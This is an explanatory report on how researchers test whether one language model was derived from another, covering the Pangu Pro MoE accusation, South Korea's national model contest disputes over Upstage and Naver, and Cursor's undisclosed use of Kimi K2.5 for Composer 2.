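The factor $n!$ allows for every possible reordering. In one experiment, the researchers discarded the vocabulary table of Qwen2.5-0.5B, switched to another developer's tokenizer and trained the model on 12 billion tokens. After 1.6 billion tokens, they couldn't detect the relationship. After 4.8 billion, all 896 columns lined up because the new table had adapted to the old weights around it. At the end of training, $c$ was 325.9, which gives a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

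That probability covers only coincidence between random starting weights, not other explanations such as a mislabelled file or two laboratories starting from the same public model.

A second approach is to run both models on the same text and compare what happens inside them. One method, REEF, compares the numbers that the models compute at each layer. *AttnDiff* (2026) changes one word in a prompt so that the text contradicts itself, then records how each attention head shifts. Llama 2 and its derivatives shifted in similar ways, while Qwen2.5-7B shifted differently. These methods need the weights and enough computing power to run both models.

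If a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can compare only outputs. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes several ways to do this. LLMmap identifies a model from its answers to carefully chosen questions. PhyloLM treats generated tokens like variants of a gene and draws a family tree from them. These comparisons can work well. In *Witness Overlap* (2026), Li, Zeng and colleagues applied an earlier output-based test to 160 related pairs of models and 2,400 control pairs. Their percentages imply that it found 146 of the related pairs and wrongly flagged one control pair.

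Models can sound alike without sharing weights. Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts. Vicuna picked up ChatGPT's style without using any of OpenAI's weights.

### HonestAGI's test of Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. The company said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper lists six names, but Bin Adil and Aamir describe the group as anonymous. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

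*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) alleges that Huawei used upcycling, in which a developer typically copies an ordinary model's feed-forward step several times to make experts, adds a router and continues training. HonestAGI concentrated on the attention tables because upcycling can initially leave them unchanged.

For each layer's four attention tables (queries, keys, values and output), HonestAGI computes the standard deviation of all the numbers, which measures how widely they are spread. For the query tables of a model with $L$ layers, this gives a curve

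$$S^Q=(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots,\sigma_L).$$

The researchers rescale each curve to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then compute the correlation between the two models' curves. If the models have different numbers of layers, the researchers stretch the shorter curve to the length of the longer one.

Suppose the invented model Larch had four layers, and the spreads of its query tables were 0.010, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.020. Sorrel's are 0.021, 0.025, 0.037 and 0.041. These are about twice as large but rise in the same proportions, so the correlation is 1. A third model with spreads of 0.010, 0.020, 0.012 and 0.018 has the same average as Larch, but its correlation with Larch is only 0.24.

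| Attention table | Correlation between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Queries | 0.867 |
| Keys | 0.928 |
| Values | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

For comparison, HonestAGI computed correlations among twelve models, and most fell between 0.3 and 0.7. It also checked known derivatives. Nvidia's fine-tune of Llama-3.1-70B and two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B had almost the same curves as the models they were based on. The most relevant check was of an earlier mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had made by upcycling a smaller Qwen model, the same kind of conversion that HonestAGI accused Huawei of making. The curves stayed similar there too. The feed-forward tables of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also matched closely.

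HonestAGI also cited a line in Huawei's code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The line shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but it is little evidence of whether Huawei copied the weights. Huawei at least kept the copyright notice, which 01.AI apparently hadn't done with the code it borrowed.

### Huawei's denial and the objections

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code and said it had followed the licences. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

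Within days, someone claiming to work on Pangu posted anonymously on GitHub, alleging that a team at Huawei had relabelled other companies' models, including Qwen, as its own. The claims remain unverified, so they add little to the evidence from the weights.

Critics also objected that the test gave high correlations for models with no known relationship. This is plausible, because HonestAGI's method reduces each table of millions of numbers to a single number, their spread. If the spread rises with depth in two models, their curves will correlate strongly even without copying. For example, spreads of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a correlation of 0.99 with spreads of 1, 2, 4 and 5. Neighbouring layers also tend to resemble each other, so 48 layers don't provide 48 independent pieces of evidence.

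Similar training could also produce similar curves. Zhang and Goldstein trained small models from different random starts on the same text. The vocabulary tables showed no sign of a relationship, but the attention tables shared some patterns. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues more generally that coarse statistics about weights are often not enough to distinguish models.

HonestAGI's own comparison was too small to answer this objection. It covered twelve models, which make only 66 pairs, and several came from Alibaba. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so the highest were close to Pangu's score. It's also unclear which Qwen models share weights. Zhang and Goldstein couldn't tell from Alibaba's technical report whether Qwen2.5-7B was trained starting from Qwen2-7B's weights.

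However, the method did very well in a broader test, in which Zhang and Goldstein ran several fingerprints on LeaFBench, a collection of models whose relationships are known. The last column shows how many of the real relationships each method finds when allowed to wrongly flag 1 percent of unrelated pairs.

| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | Internal activity | 89.2% | 63.4% |
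| HuRef | Weights | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| HonestAGI's | Spread of attention weights | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Zhang and Goldstein's | Alignment of vocabulary tables | 100% | 100% |

The critics are therefore right that a high correlation can be misleading, but HonestAGI's test rarely gave misleading results on this collection. Pangu may be a harder case because Huawei reported training it on 13 trillion tokens, far more than a typical fine-tune receives, and if HonestAGI is right, the architecture changed too. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu in a further comparison of 25 models and listed it as a model "of unclear origin".

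The evidence supports a serious suspicion that Huawei started from Qwen, but it isn't conclusive. Comparing the attention tables number by number would be more convincing than comparing four curves. Huawei could also release copies of the weights from early in training. If it started from random numbers, the first copies should not resemble Qwen's weights.

HonestAGI went further than its evidence when it accused Huawei of violating copyright. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, so Huawei was free to train it further if it kept the notices. If the claim about the weights is true, Huawei's main offence was saying it had trained the model from scratch.

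### How false alarms change what a match proves

Suppose 1,000 developers say they trained their models from scratch, but 20 of them secretly started from Qwen. A test that catches 95 percent of copies would find 19 of the 20. How much a match proves then depends mostly on how often the test wrongly flags the other 980.

| False-alarm rate | Copies found | Honest developers accused | Share of matches that are real |
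|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 1% | 19 | About 10 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 19 | About 1 | 95% |

With the 5 percent rate, most of the accusations are false, even though the test sounds accurate. The general rule is

$$\text{odds after a match}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{share of copies the test catches}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

Here the odds before the test are 20 to 980. If the investigator has good reason to think that a particular developer copied Qwen, and starts with even odds, the same 5 percent test raises them to 19 to 1. This is why the bamboo slips mattered so much in the Llama3-V case. They were evidence that didn't depend on the weight comparison, so each made the other more convincing. The attention and feed-forward curves in the Pangu case come from the same method applied to the same two models, so they strengthen each other less.

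Comparing a model with many possible parents also raises the chance of a false match. If HonestAGI compared Pangu with eleven other models and each comparison had an independent 1 percent chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match would be about 10 percent.

A low false-alarm rate is hard to establish. Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA to avoid false accusations above all. The program reports a match only if it estimates a probability of at least 90 percent, and it reports anything between 50 and 90 percent as inconclusive. They tested it on 13 real relationships and 107 false ones, and it made no mistakes, which they describe as "no errors at this scale". But a test with a false-alarm rate of 2.8 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no errors in 107 cases. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 27 of the 980 honest developers.

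### Working out which model came first

Most of these tests are symmetrical, so they can show that two models are related but not which one was derived from the other. That didn't matter much for Pangu, because Qwen2.5-14B came out first. It matters more on Hugging Face, where thousands of related models may appear within months and upload dates can be misleading.

Li and colleagues found a way to tell a parent model from its child by comparing them with a third related model. It relies on the fact that two fine-tunes of the same model usually move its weights in unrelated directions. Suppose a model has two weights, and Larch's are (0, 0). One developer fine-tunes it to (1, 0) and another to (0, 1). The directions from Larch to the two fine-tunes are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. From the first fine-tune, the direction to Larch is (−1, 0) and the direction to the other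 fine-tune is (−1, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The method identifies the parent as the model from which the directions to its relatives differ most.

The researchers tested this method on 176 language models from 16 families, and it identified the parent correctly in 95.3 percent of decisions. A variant also identified the original base model in all 16 families. By contrast, Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models' descriptions on Hugging Face tend to change in the same direction, which may happen even when the models' weights don't converge.

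The method starts from models known to belong to one family, and the 95.3 percent applies to pairs already known to be parent and child. Li and colleagues also took their reference answers mainly from what developers had reported on Hugging Face, so any errors in those reports would carry over. Bin Adil and Aamir avoided this by relying on official documentation, but they had only 15 test models.

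In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) rebuild whole family trees using only the probabilities that each model assigns to chosen texts, without seeing any weights. Suppose Sorrel is Larch fine-tuned on law, and Rowan, another invented model, is Sorrel fine-tuned on medicine. Sorrel assigns higher probabilities to legal text than Larch does, and Rowan inherits much of that gain. Rowan is therefore better than Larch at both law and medicine, but better than Sorrel only at medicine, so Sorrel is the likelier parent. A program scores every possible parent-child pair this way and picks the tree with the highest total.

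The team made 25 small trees from three base models and seven fine-tuning tasks. The method identified 74 percent of parents correctly when the chosen texts were the actual training examples. Guessing would get about 17 percent right in a tree of seven models.

This result depends on conditions that investigators rarely have. The researchers assume that they know every task used for fine-tuning and the original base model, although they also offer a way to estimate the base model. They used the same training settings throughout each tree and excluded merges, which have several parents. They also assume that no model is missing from the collection. If Sorrel had not been published, the method would still have to give Rowan a parent, and would probably choose Larch.

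Other developers may want to be named as a parent when they aren't one. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider someone who takes a popular model's grandparent and claims to have made that model's direct parent. Their method checks whether the change in the weights matches the change in the model's knowledge. They assume a trusted authority can inspect both models' weights and the parent's starting weights. Even with that access, the method can only disprove a claim of parentage, because a match is necessary but not sufficient.

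Estimates for merged models can also mislead when an ancestor is missing from the list of candidates. Bin Adil and Aamir can estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge. For Monarch-7B, whose developer had published merge weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But when they analysed a descendant of Monarch and left Monarch off the list, the program assigned 44 percent to one of the descendant's grandparents. The program correctly did not classify the descendant as a merge, but anyone who looked only at the percentages could have credited the wrong people.

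The same thing could have happened with Llama3-V. An investigator who compared it with Llama 3 but had never heard of MiniCPM would have found a real relationship and given Meta all the credit.

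## South Korea's national model contest: what counts as built from scratch

The developers of Llama3-V and Pangu Pro MoE risked their reputations when outsiders questioned where their weights came from. In South Korea, developers also risked losing government support, because the science ministry was running a contest to find the best domestic models. In January 2026, one contestant, Upstage, was wrongly accused of copying weights. Two weeks later, the ministry disqualified another, Naver, over weights that Naver acknowledged using.

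### The contest and its rule

The Ministry of Science and ICT announced the Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. It wanted models that Korean organisations could train, change and run without relying on a foreign laboratory. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the project as a tournament. Fifteen groups applied, and in August the ministry chose five: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to drop one team about every six months until two remained, then support those two through 2027.

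The whole budget is about $350 million. For the first round, the government rented computing power equal to about 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs from SK Telecom and Naver and divided it among the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts that all five teams could use, and gave each team about $2 million to buy more. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, which only Upstage accepted.

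According to AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026), the July 2025 guidelines required teams to develop their models in Korea from design through pretraining, and excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. But some people in the industry pointed out that the guidelines didn't explicitly rule out external components.

The ministry stated the rule most clearly on 15 January 2026, when it announced the first results. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, said the core requirement was that "after initializing the weights, the model conducts training on its own" and forms its weights through that training, as translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026). On this reading, a team may copy another model's layout, as 01.AI did with Llama's, but not its trained weights.

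### The charge against Solar Open

Upstage presented its entry, Solar Open 100B, on 30 December 2025. The model is a mixture of experts that has 102.6 billion weights and uses 12 billion of them for each token. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to pretrain it on 20 trillion tokens in three months with 480 Nvidia B200 GPUs. That is about 1.04 million GPU-hours, almost the same as for LLaMA-65B, but on much faster chips.

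The engineers compared their design with four published models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5. They tested several choices on a prototype with 10 billion weights. They kept the design of the experts close to that of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with one shared expert and a router that picks eight of 128 others.

On 1 January Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller version of GLM-4.5. Ko called it highly regrettable that a suspected copy had entered a taxpayer-funded contest. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the main evidence was a 96.8 percent similarity between parts of the two models' normalisation layers.

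In both models, each of these layers is a single list of 4,096 RMSNorm weights. Ko compared the lists by cosine similarity. On larger tables of weights, this measure is close to 1 for a copy and close to 0 for an unrelated model, so a score of 0.968 looked like strong evidence of copying.

### Why unrelated normalisation weights look alike

Most tables in a language model contain positive and negative numbers that average about zero, so the products in the cosine formula tend to cancel out if two models are unrelated. But normalisation weights usually start at 1 and stay mostly positive, so their products add up even when the models are unrelated.

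Take two short lists, $a=(1.1,\,0.9,\,1.1,\,0.9)$ and $b=(1.1,\,1.1,\,0.9,\,0.9)$. Knowing whether a number in $a$ is high or low doesn't help you guess the number in the same position in $b$. Their cosine similarity is still

$$\frac{1.21+0.99+0.99+0.81}{\sqrt{4.04}\,\sqrt{4.04}}=\frac{4.00}{4.04}\approx 0.990.$$

Subtracting the average, 1, from every number gives (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1). The products of the matching numbers are 0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and 0.01, which add up to zero, so the similarity is zero. The first score was high only because both lists were close to (1, 1, 1, 1). Cosine similarity after subtracting each list's average is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which measures whether the two lists rise and fall in the same places.

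The same reasoning works for long lists. If two unrelated lists both have average μ and standard deviation σ, their products average μ² and their squares average μ² + σ², so

$$\cos(a,b)\approx\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{1+(\sigma/\mu)^2}.$$

Two unrelated models could produce Ko's figure of 0.968 if the standard deviation of their normalisation weights were about 18 percent of the mean.

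Ko's own company, Sionic AI, later checked this with real models. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* adds comparisons with INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently. The table shows each pair's results at the layer where their cosine similarity was highest.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | After subtracting the averages |
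|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Fine-tune and base | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | None | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | None | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar Open resembled GLM no more closely than Microsoft's model did. Sionic AI also compared every Solar layer with every GLM layer. If Solar were a copy, each of its layers should match the GLM layer in the same position much better than it matches the others. But the average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for layers in different positions.

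The near-zero correlation makes it very unlikely that Solar Open is a simple fine-tune of GLM. It doesn't rule out a disguised copy, because shuffling the 4,096 positions throughout a copied model would also bring the correlation down to about zero. Sionic AI concluded that normalisation weights alone aren't enough to establish whether one model derives from another.

### The training records and Ko's retreat

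Upstage presented stronger evidence the day after Ko's post. According to the technology news site Digital Today, about 70 people from industry and government came to the company's office in Seoul, and about 2,000 watched at once on YouTube. Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive, showed them training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, Solar Open's loss should start near ln 196,608, or 12.2. A model that began with all of GLM's weights and vocabulary would start much lower. But a model that began with GLM's weights and new vocabulary tables could start just as high. Early checkpoints are therefore better evidence, because comparing their other tables directly with GLM's would reveal any copied weights.

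Upstage chose what to show, and the audience couldn't check months of training in an afternoon. But faking a consistent set of logs and checkpoints would be difficult. Kevin Ko, a machine-learning researcher at the Korean internet company Kakao, also concluded that Solar Open was not derived from GLM.

Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. Kim correctly said that the normalisation weights made up only 0.0004 percent of the model, since two lists of 4,096 weights in each of 48 layers come to 393,216. But Kim also said this showed that the other 99.9996 percent was completely different from other models, which doesn't follow, because the comparison hadn't tested those weights. Kim also reported that about 80,000 of Solar Open's tokenizer entries, or 41 percent, appeared in GLM's vocabulary. The overlap is 53 percent of GLM's roughly 150,000 entries. Both figures are below the 70 percent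 or more that Kim said was normal for tokenizers of the same family.

Ko had meanwhile deleted the first report and changed the accusation. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, Ko now said the models looked similar because Upstage had reused most of GLM's training code. Ko wrote that such reuse was common in research, but that developers customarily disclosed the source from the start. Kim replied that major developers don't publish their training code, so Upstage couldn't have reused it.

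On 3 January Ko apologised to Kim and others in the industry. Ko said it had seemed right to raise the issue quickly, before further checks, because the model was a matter of national interest. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, thanked both chief executives and said the debate had shown "a bright future for Korean AI".

### Credit for the code

Ko's complaint about credit was better founded for the code Upstage had published for running the model. Kim said parts of it came from Hugging Face's open-source library, whose Apache 2.0 licence allows such reuse, and that Upstage had updated its notice to cite the source accurately.

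A Chinese-language post about the model's code, *关于Solar-Open-100B模型源码注释引用来源的疑问*, questioned that citation. The comment at the top of the file named GLM-4's ordinary version as the source, but the poster found the code more similar to Hugging Face's code for the mixture-of-experts version. If so, Upstage cited the wrong file, which is a smaller fault than leaving out the notice altogether.

SK Telecom faced a similar complaint about code linked to DeepSeek. Both it and Upstage answered that such code only helps people run a finished model and doesn't affect its training. The ministry agreed. Ryu told reporters that experts had criticised how the two companies cited their references, but saw this as an ethical shortcoming and not a reason to fail them.

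### Naver's Qwen encoder

Naver's case did involve weights. Its models process images as well as text using a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into lists of numbers for the language model. Naver acknowledged using the encoder and weights from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B. AJP reports that the two encoders' weights had a cosine similarity of 99.5 percent. This is much better evidence than Ko's 96.8 percent if it covers the encoder's main tables, whose numbers typically average about zero.

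In the first evaluation, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25. LG came first and NC AI last, so NC AI should have been the only team to leave, but the ministry disqualified Naver as well. Ryu said that using external encoders was common during development, but that Naver had used existing weights for its video and audio encoders "in a frozen state", meaning training didn't update them.

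Naver's papers only partly support this explanation. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a vision encoder that "remains unfrozen throughout training" so that it can learn about Korean landmarks and writing. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes its vision encoder the same way, but reports that Naver kept a pretrained audio encoder frozen. The 99.5 percent similarity is also consistent with Naver having trained the vision encoder a little further, because a frozen copy should match exactly.

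Ryu's reason therefore seems right for the audio encoder but wrong for the vision encoder. The decision could still stand, since neither encoder meets the broader requirement that a team form the weights through its own training. Naver could also have been clearer about what it borrowed. In describing the vision encoder, the 32B paper credits Qwen2.5-VL for the architecture but doesn't identify the source of the starting weights.

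Some coverage made the borrowing sound much larger. Jie reported in The Investor, a Korean business publication, that the ministry had objected to Naver "fine-tuning existing overseas models". But Naver's paper describes pretraining the 32-billion-weight language model itself, on 6 trillion tokens in the first stage alone.

Naver said that the borrowed part was small and replaceable, and that it had its own encoders. Ryu replied that Naver gave this explanation after the evaluation had ended and hadn't asked about encoders beforehand. The ministry opened an extra round to fill the empty place. Naver chose not to enter, and Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people, won.

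### The second evaluation

The teams kept borrowing published designs, which Ryu's rule allowed. According to Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, Solar Open 2 combines Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention with grouped-query attention, and the test version of Motif's model draws on DeepSeek V4. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has about the same dimensions as DeepSeek-V3.

Upstage also copied about 2.3 percent of Solar Open 2's starting weights from the first Solar Open, as the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains. Strictly speaking, Upstage didn't train the new model entirely from scratch. But it had trained the copied weights itself, so the ministry's objection to relying on someone else's weights doesn't apply.

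The ministry eliminated Motif on 18 August 2026 and published the full scores nine days later, as reported in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026). The second column adds each model's score on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, as reported in *모티프 'Motif 3', 독파모 글로벌 평가 '1위'...업스테이지·SK텔레콤 2·3위* (서, 2026).

| Team | Intelligence Index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
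|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif had the best benchmark results but lost badly in the user tests. If it had received LG's user score, it would have tied with SK Telecom for first place. Kan and colleagues call the result baffling. They point out that users knew which company had made each model and may have favoured famous names. They also criticise the expert review for vague criteria such as "future plans", which suit large companies. The ministry replied that it had worked out the criteria with the teams and that none had objected to the final version.

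By November the ministry and the teams were discussing whether to hide company and model names in the next user test, according to 김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*. The ministry now plans to choose the final two teams in February 2027.

### A strict rule or open components

Ryu defended the strict rule by saying that teams shouldn't be "free-riding on someone else's training experience". This is a good argument if the government wants people who know how to train models as well as a model it can use now. A team that downloads an encoder learns how to connect it but may not be able to make a better one if Alibaba stops publishing them. The rule is also fairer to teams that use part of their limited computing power to train every component themselves.

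Supporters of the project also worry that foreign governments could cut off access. Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls* cites US restrictions on exports of Mythos, an Anthropic model. This risk is a strong reason not to depend on a service that runs on foreign servers, but it applies less to Naver's vision encoder, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5-VL-32B under Apache 2.0 and can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

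Some developers told AJP that control over data and deployment matters more than where components come from. Reusing a good encoder would also leave more computing power for the language model, where Korean teams have more to add. If the encoder is small and replaceable, as Naver said, South Korea would lose little by allowing teams to reuse one.

A rule about weights also doesn't cover other ways of using somebody else's training. Upstage trained its first Solar Open on 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, nearly a quarter of the pretraining total, and generated all of it with open models. Synthetic text made up as much as 64 percent of the mixture in the later phases. Upstage passed because it didn't use those models' weights. But the training behind them probably shaped Solar Open more than a borrowed audio encoder shaped Naver's language model.

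Even so, a rule about weights is practical because experts can check it by comparing models and inspecting checkpoints. Measuring how much a model had learned from synthetic text would be much harder. The ministry's bigger mistake was leaving the treatment of encoders unclear until the teams had submitted their models. If Naver really had its own encoders, a clear rule in July 2025 would have given it time to use them.

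Ryu promised more specific standards, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team does itself. A team could then use an outside encoder and lose some points instead of being eliminated. For this scoring to work, the ministry would need every team to list its inherited weights before the evaluation, including any it had trained further.

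## Cursor's Composer 2: a base model left out of the announcement

Naver lost its place in South Korea's contest because it had started from another company's weights. Cursor, a San Francisco company that sells an AI code editor, faced no such rule when it built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But it made the mistake of announcing Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning Kimi, and a user found the connection within hours.

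### From accusation to endorsement

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March, as SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026) reported that day. In *Introducing Composer 2*, the company credited the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run", which gave it "a far stronger base" for reinforcement learning. Specialists would have known that continued pretraining has to start from an existing model, but other readers could easily have assumed that the base was Cursor's own. Cursor later added a mention of its technical report to the post, but the post still didn't name Kimi.

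A developer who posts as Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a program that could read it. According to VentureBeat, one request contained the model's identifier, `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Anysphere is Cursor's legal name, "k2p5" stands for K2.5, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it again.

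Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, replied angrily in a post quoted in Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*. Du wrote that Composer 2's tokenizer was "identical to our Kimi tokenizer" and asked Cursor co-founder Michael Truell why the company wasn't respecting Kimi's licence or paying fees. At least one colleague also confirmed the connection. They later deleted their posts.

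Neither clue proved that Cursor had used Kimi's weights, because any developer can reuse a tokenizer and an identifier is only a label. Cursor keeps Composer 2's weights private, so outsiders couldn't run the comparisons that others had run on Pangu. But Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the link within hours. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged that Cursor should have named the base from the start.

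On 20 March Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, under "an authorized commercial partnership". Du may not have known about the arrangement. The companies may also have reached some agreement after the complaint, but they haven't published any terms.

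VentureBeat suspects that Cursor kept quiet because investors had valued it at $29.3 billion partly because they saw it as a research company, and because a Chinese base model might worry customers. Both motives are plausible, but Cursor has admitted only to a mistake, and it would probably have renamed the model if it had been determined to hide the connection.

### What Cursor added

Later that month, Cursor described its work in detail in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Chan, Shalaby and colleagues, 2026). In *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post about the report, Rush names Kimi K2.5 in the first paragraph and thanks its developers.

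Cursor compared several possible base models and has named three, all Chinese. It tested them on factual questions about coding and on reconstructing files after many edits, and measured their loss on its private code. Lower numbers are better in the last two columns.

| Base model | Coding questions answered correctly | Average error in reconstructed files (characters) | Total loss on Cursor's code (millions) |
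|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 |

DeepSeek's model did best on two of the three tests, but Cursor chose Kimi because its results were generally strong and it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. All three models use attention methods that DeepSeek developed, so Composer 2 would have built on DeepSeek's work whichever one Cursor picked. VentureBeat argues that the open American models were too small for this job. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, uses 5.1 billion weights per token, compared with Kimi's 32 billion. Cursor doesn't discuss any American candidates.

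Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining on a large dataset made up mostly of code. Most of this training used sequences of about 32,000 tokens. A shorter stage at 256,000 tokens and a little fine-tuning on coding tasks followed. To find out whether the extra pretraining would still matter after reinforcement learning, Cursor ran an experiment on a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It continued that model's pretraining for three different lengths of time, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss on code later earned higher rewards. Cursor used the Qwen model to work out its training recipe, but Composer 2 contains none of that model's weights.

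For the reinforcement learning, Cursor gave the model coding tasks in close copies of real Cursor sessions, with the same tools for editing files, searching code and running commands. The model attempts each task several times. A program scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. If the scores are $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and their average is $\bar r$, attempt $i$ counts in proportion to

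$$A_i=r_i-\bar r.$$

Many developers also divide each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the scores. Cursor decided not to, because dividing can penalize a slight flaw as severely as a failure. Suppose three attempts score 1 and the fourth fails, scoring 0. The failure is 0.75 below the average, or 1.73 standard deviations. Now suppose all four attempts succeed, but one scores 0.98 instead of 1 because its code is slightly untidy. It is only 0.015 below the average, but that is also 1.73 standard deviations.

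Cursor also wanted quick answers to easy requests without discouraging long work on hard ones. It subtracted a penalty

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)},$$

where $x$ combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With $k=1$ and $q=\tfrac12$, for instance, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points, the next 5 cost another 2, and the next 7 cost another 2. Extra effort therefore costs less and less as a task gets longer.

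Long tasks also produce more text than the model can take in at once. Composer 2 therefore summarises its work, in about 1,000 tokens according to VentureBeat, and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the code, so the model learns which details it will need later. Cursor introduced this technique with Composer 1.5.

The scores below are percentages from Chan and colleagues. CursorBench is Cursor's private test, SWE-bench Multilingual consists mainly of bugs to fix, and Terminal-Bench contains tasks that a model carries out by typing commands.

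| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | – | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4, tested by Cursor | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 beat its base by 25.3 points on CursorBench. The test's tasks come from Cursor engineers' real work, and the median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. CursorBench is therefore probably closer to what customers want. But Composer 2 had trained in the tools the test uses and Kimi hadn't, so some of the gain comes from familiarity with Cursor. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 beat Moonshot's own figure for Kimi by a still substantial 10.9 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain was only 0.7 points.

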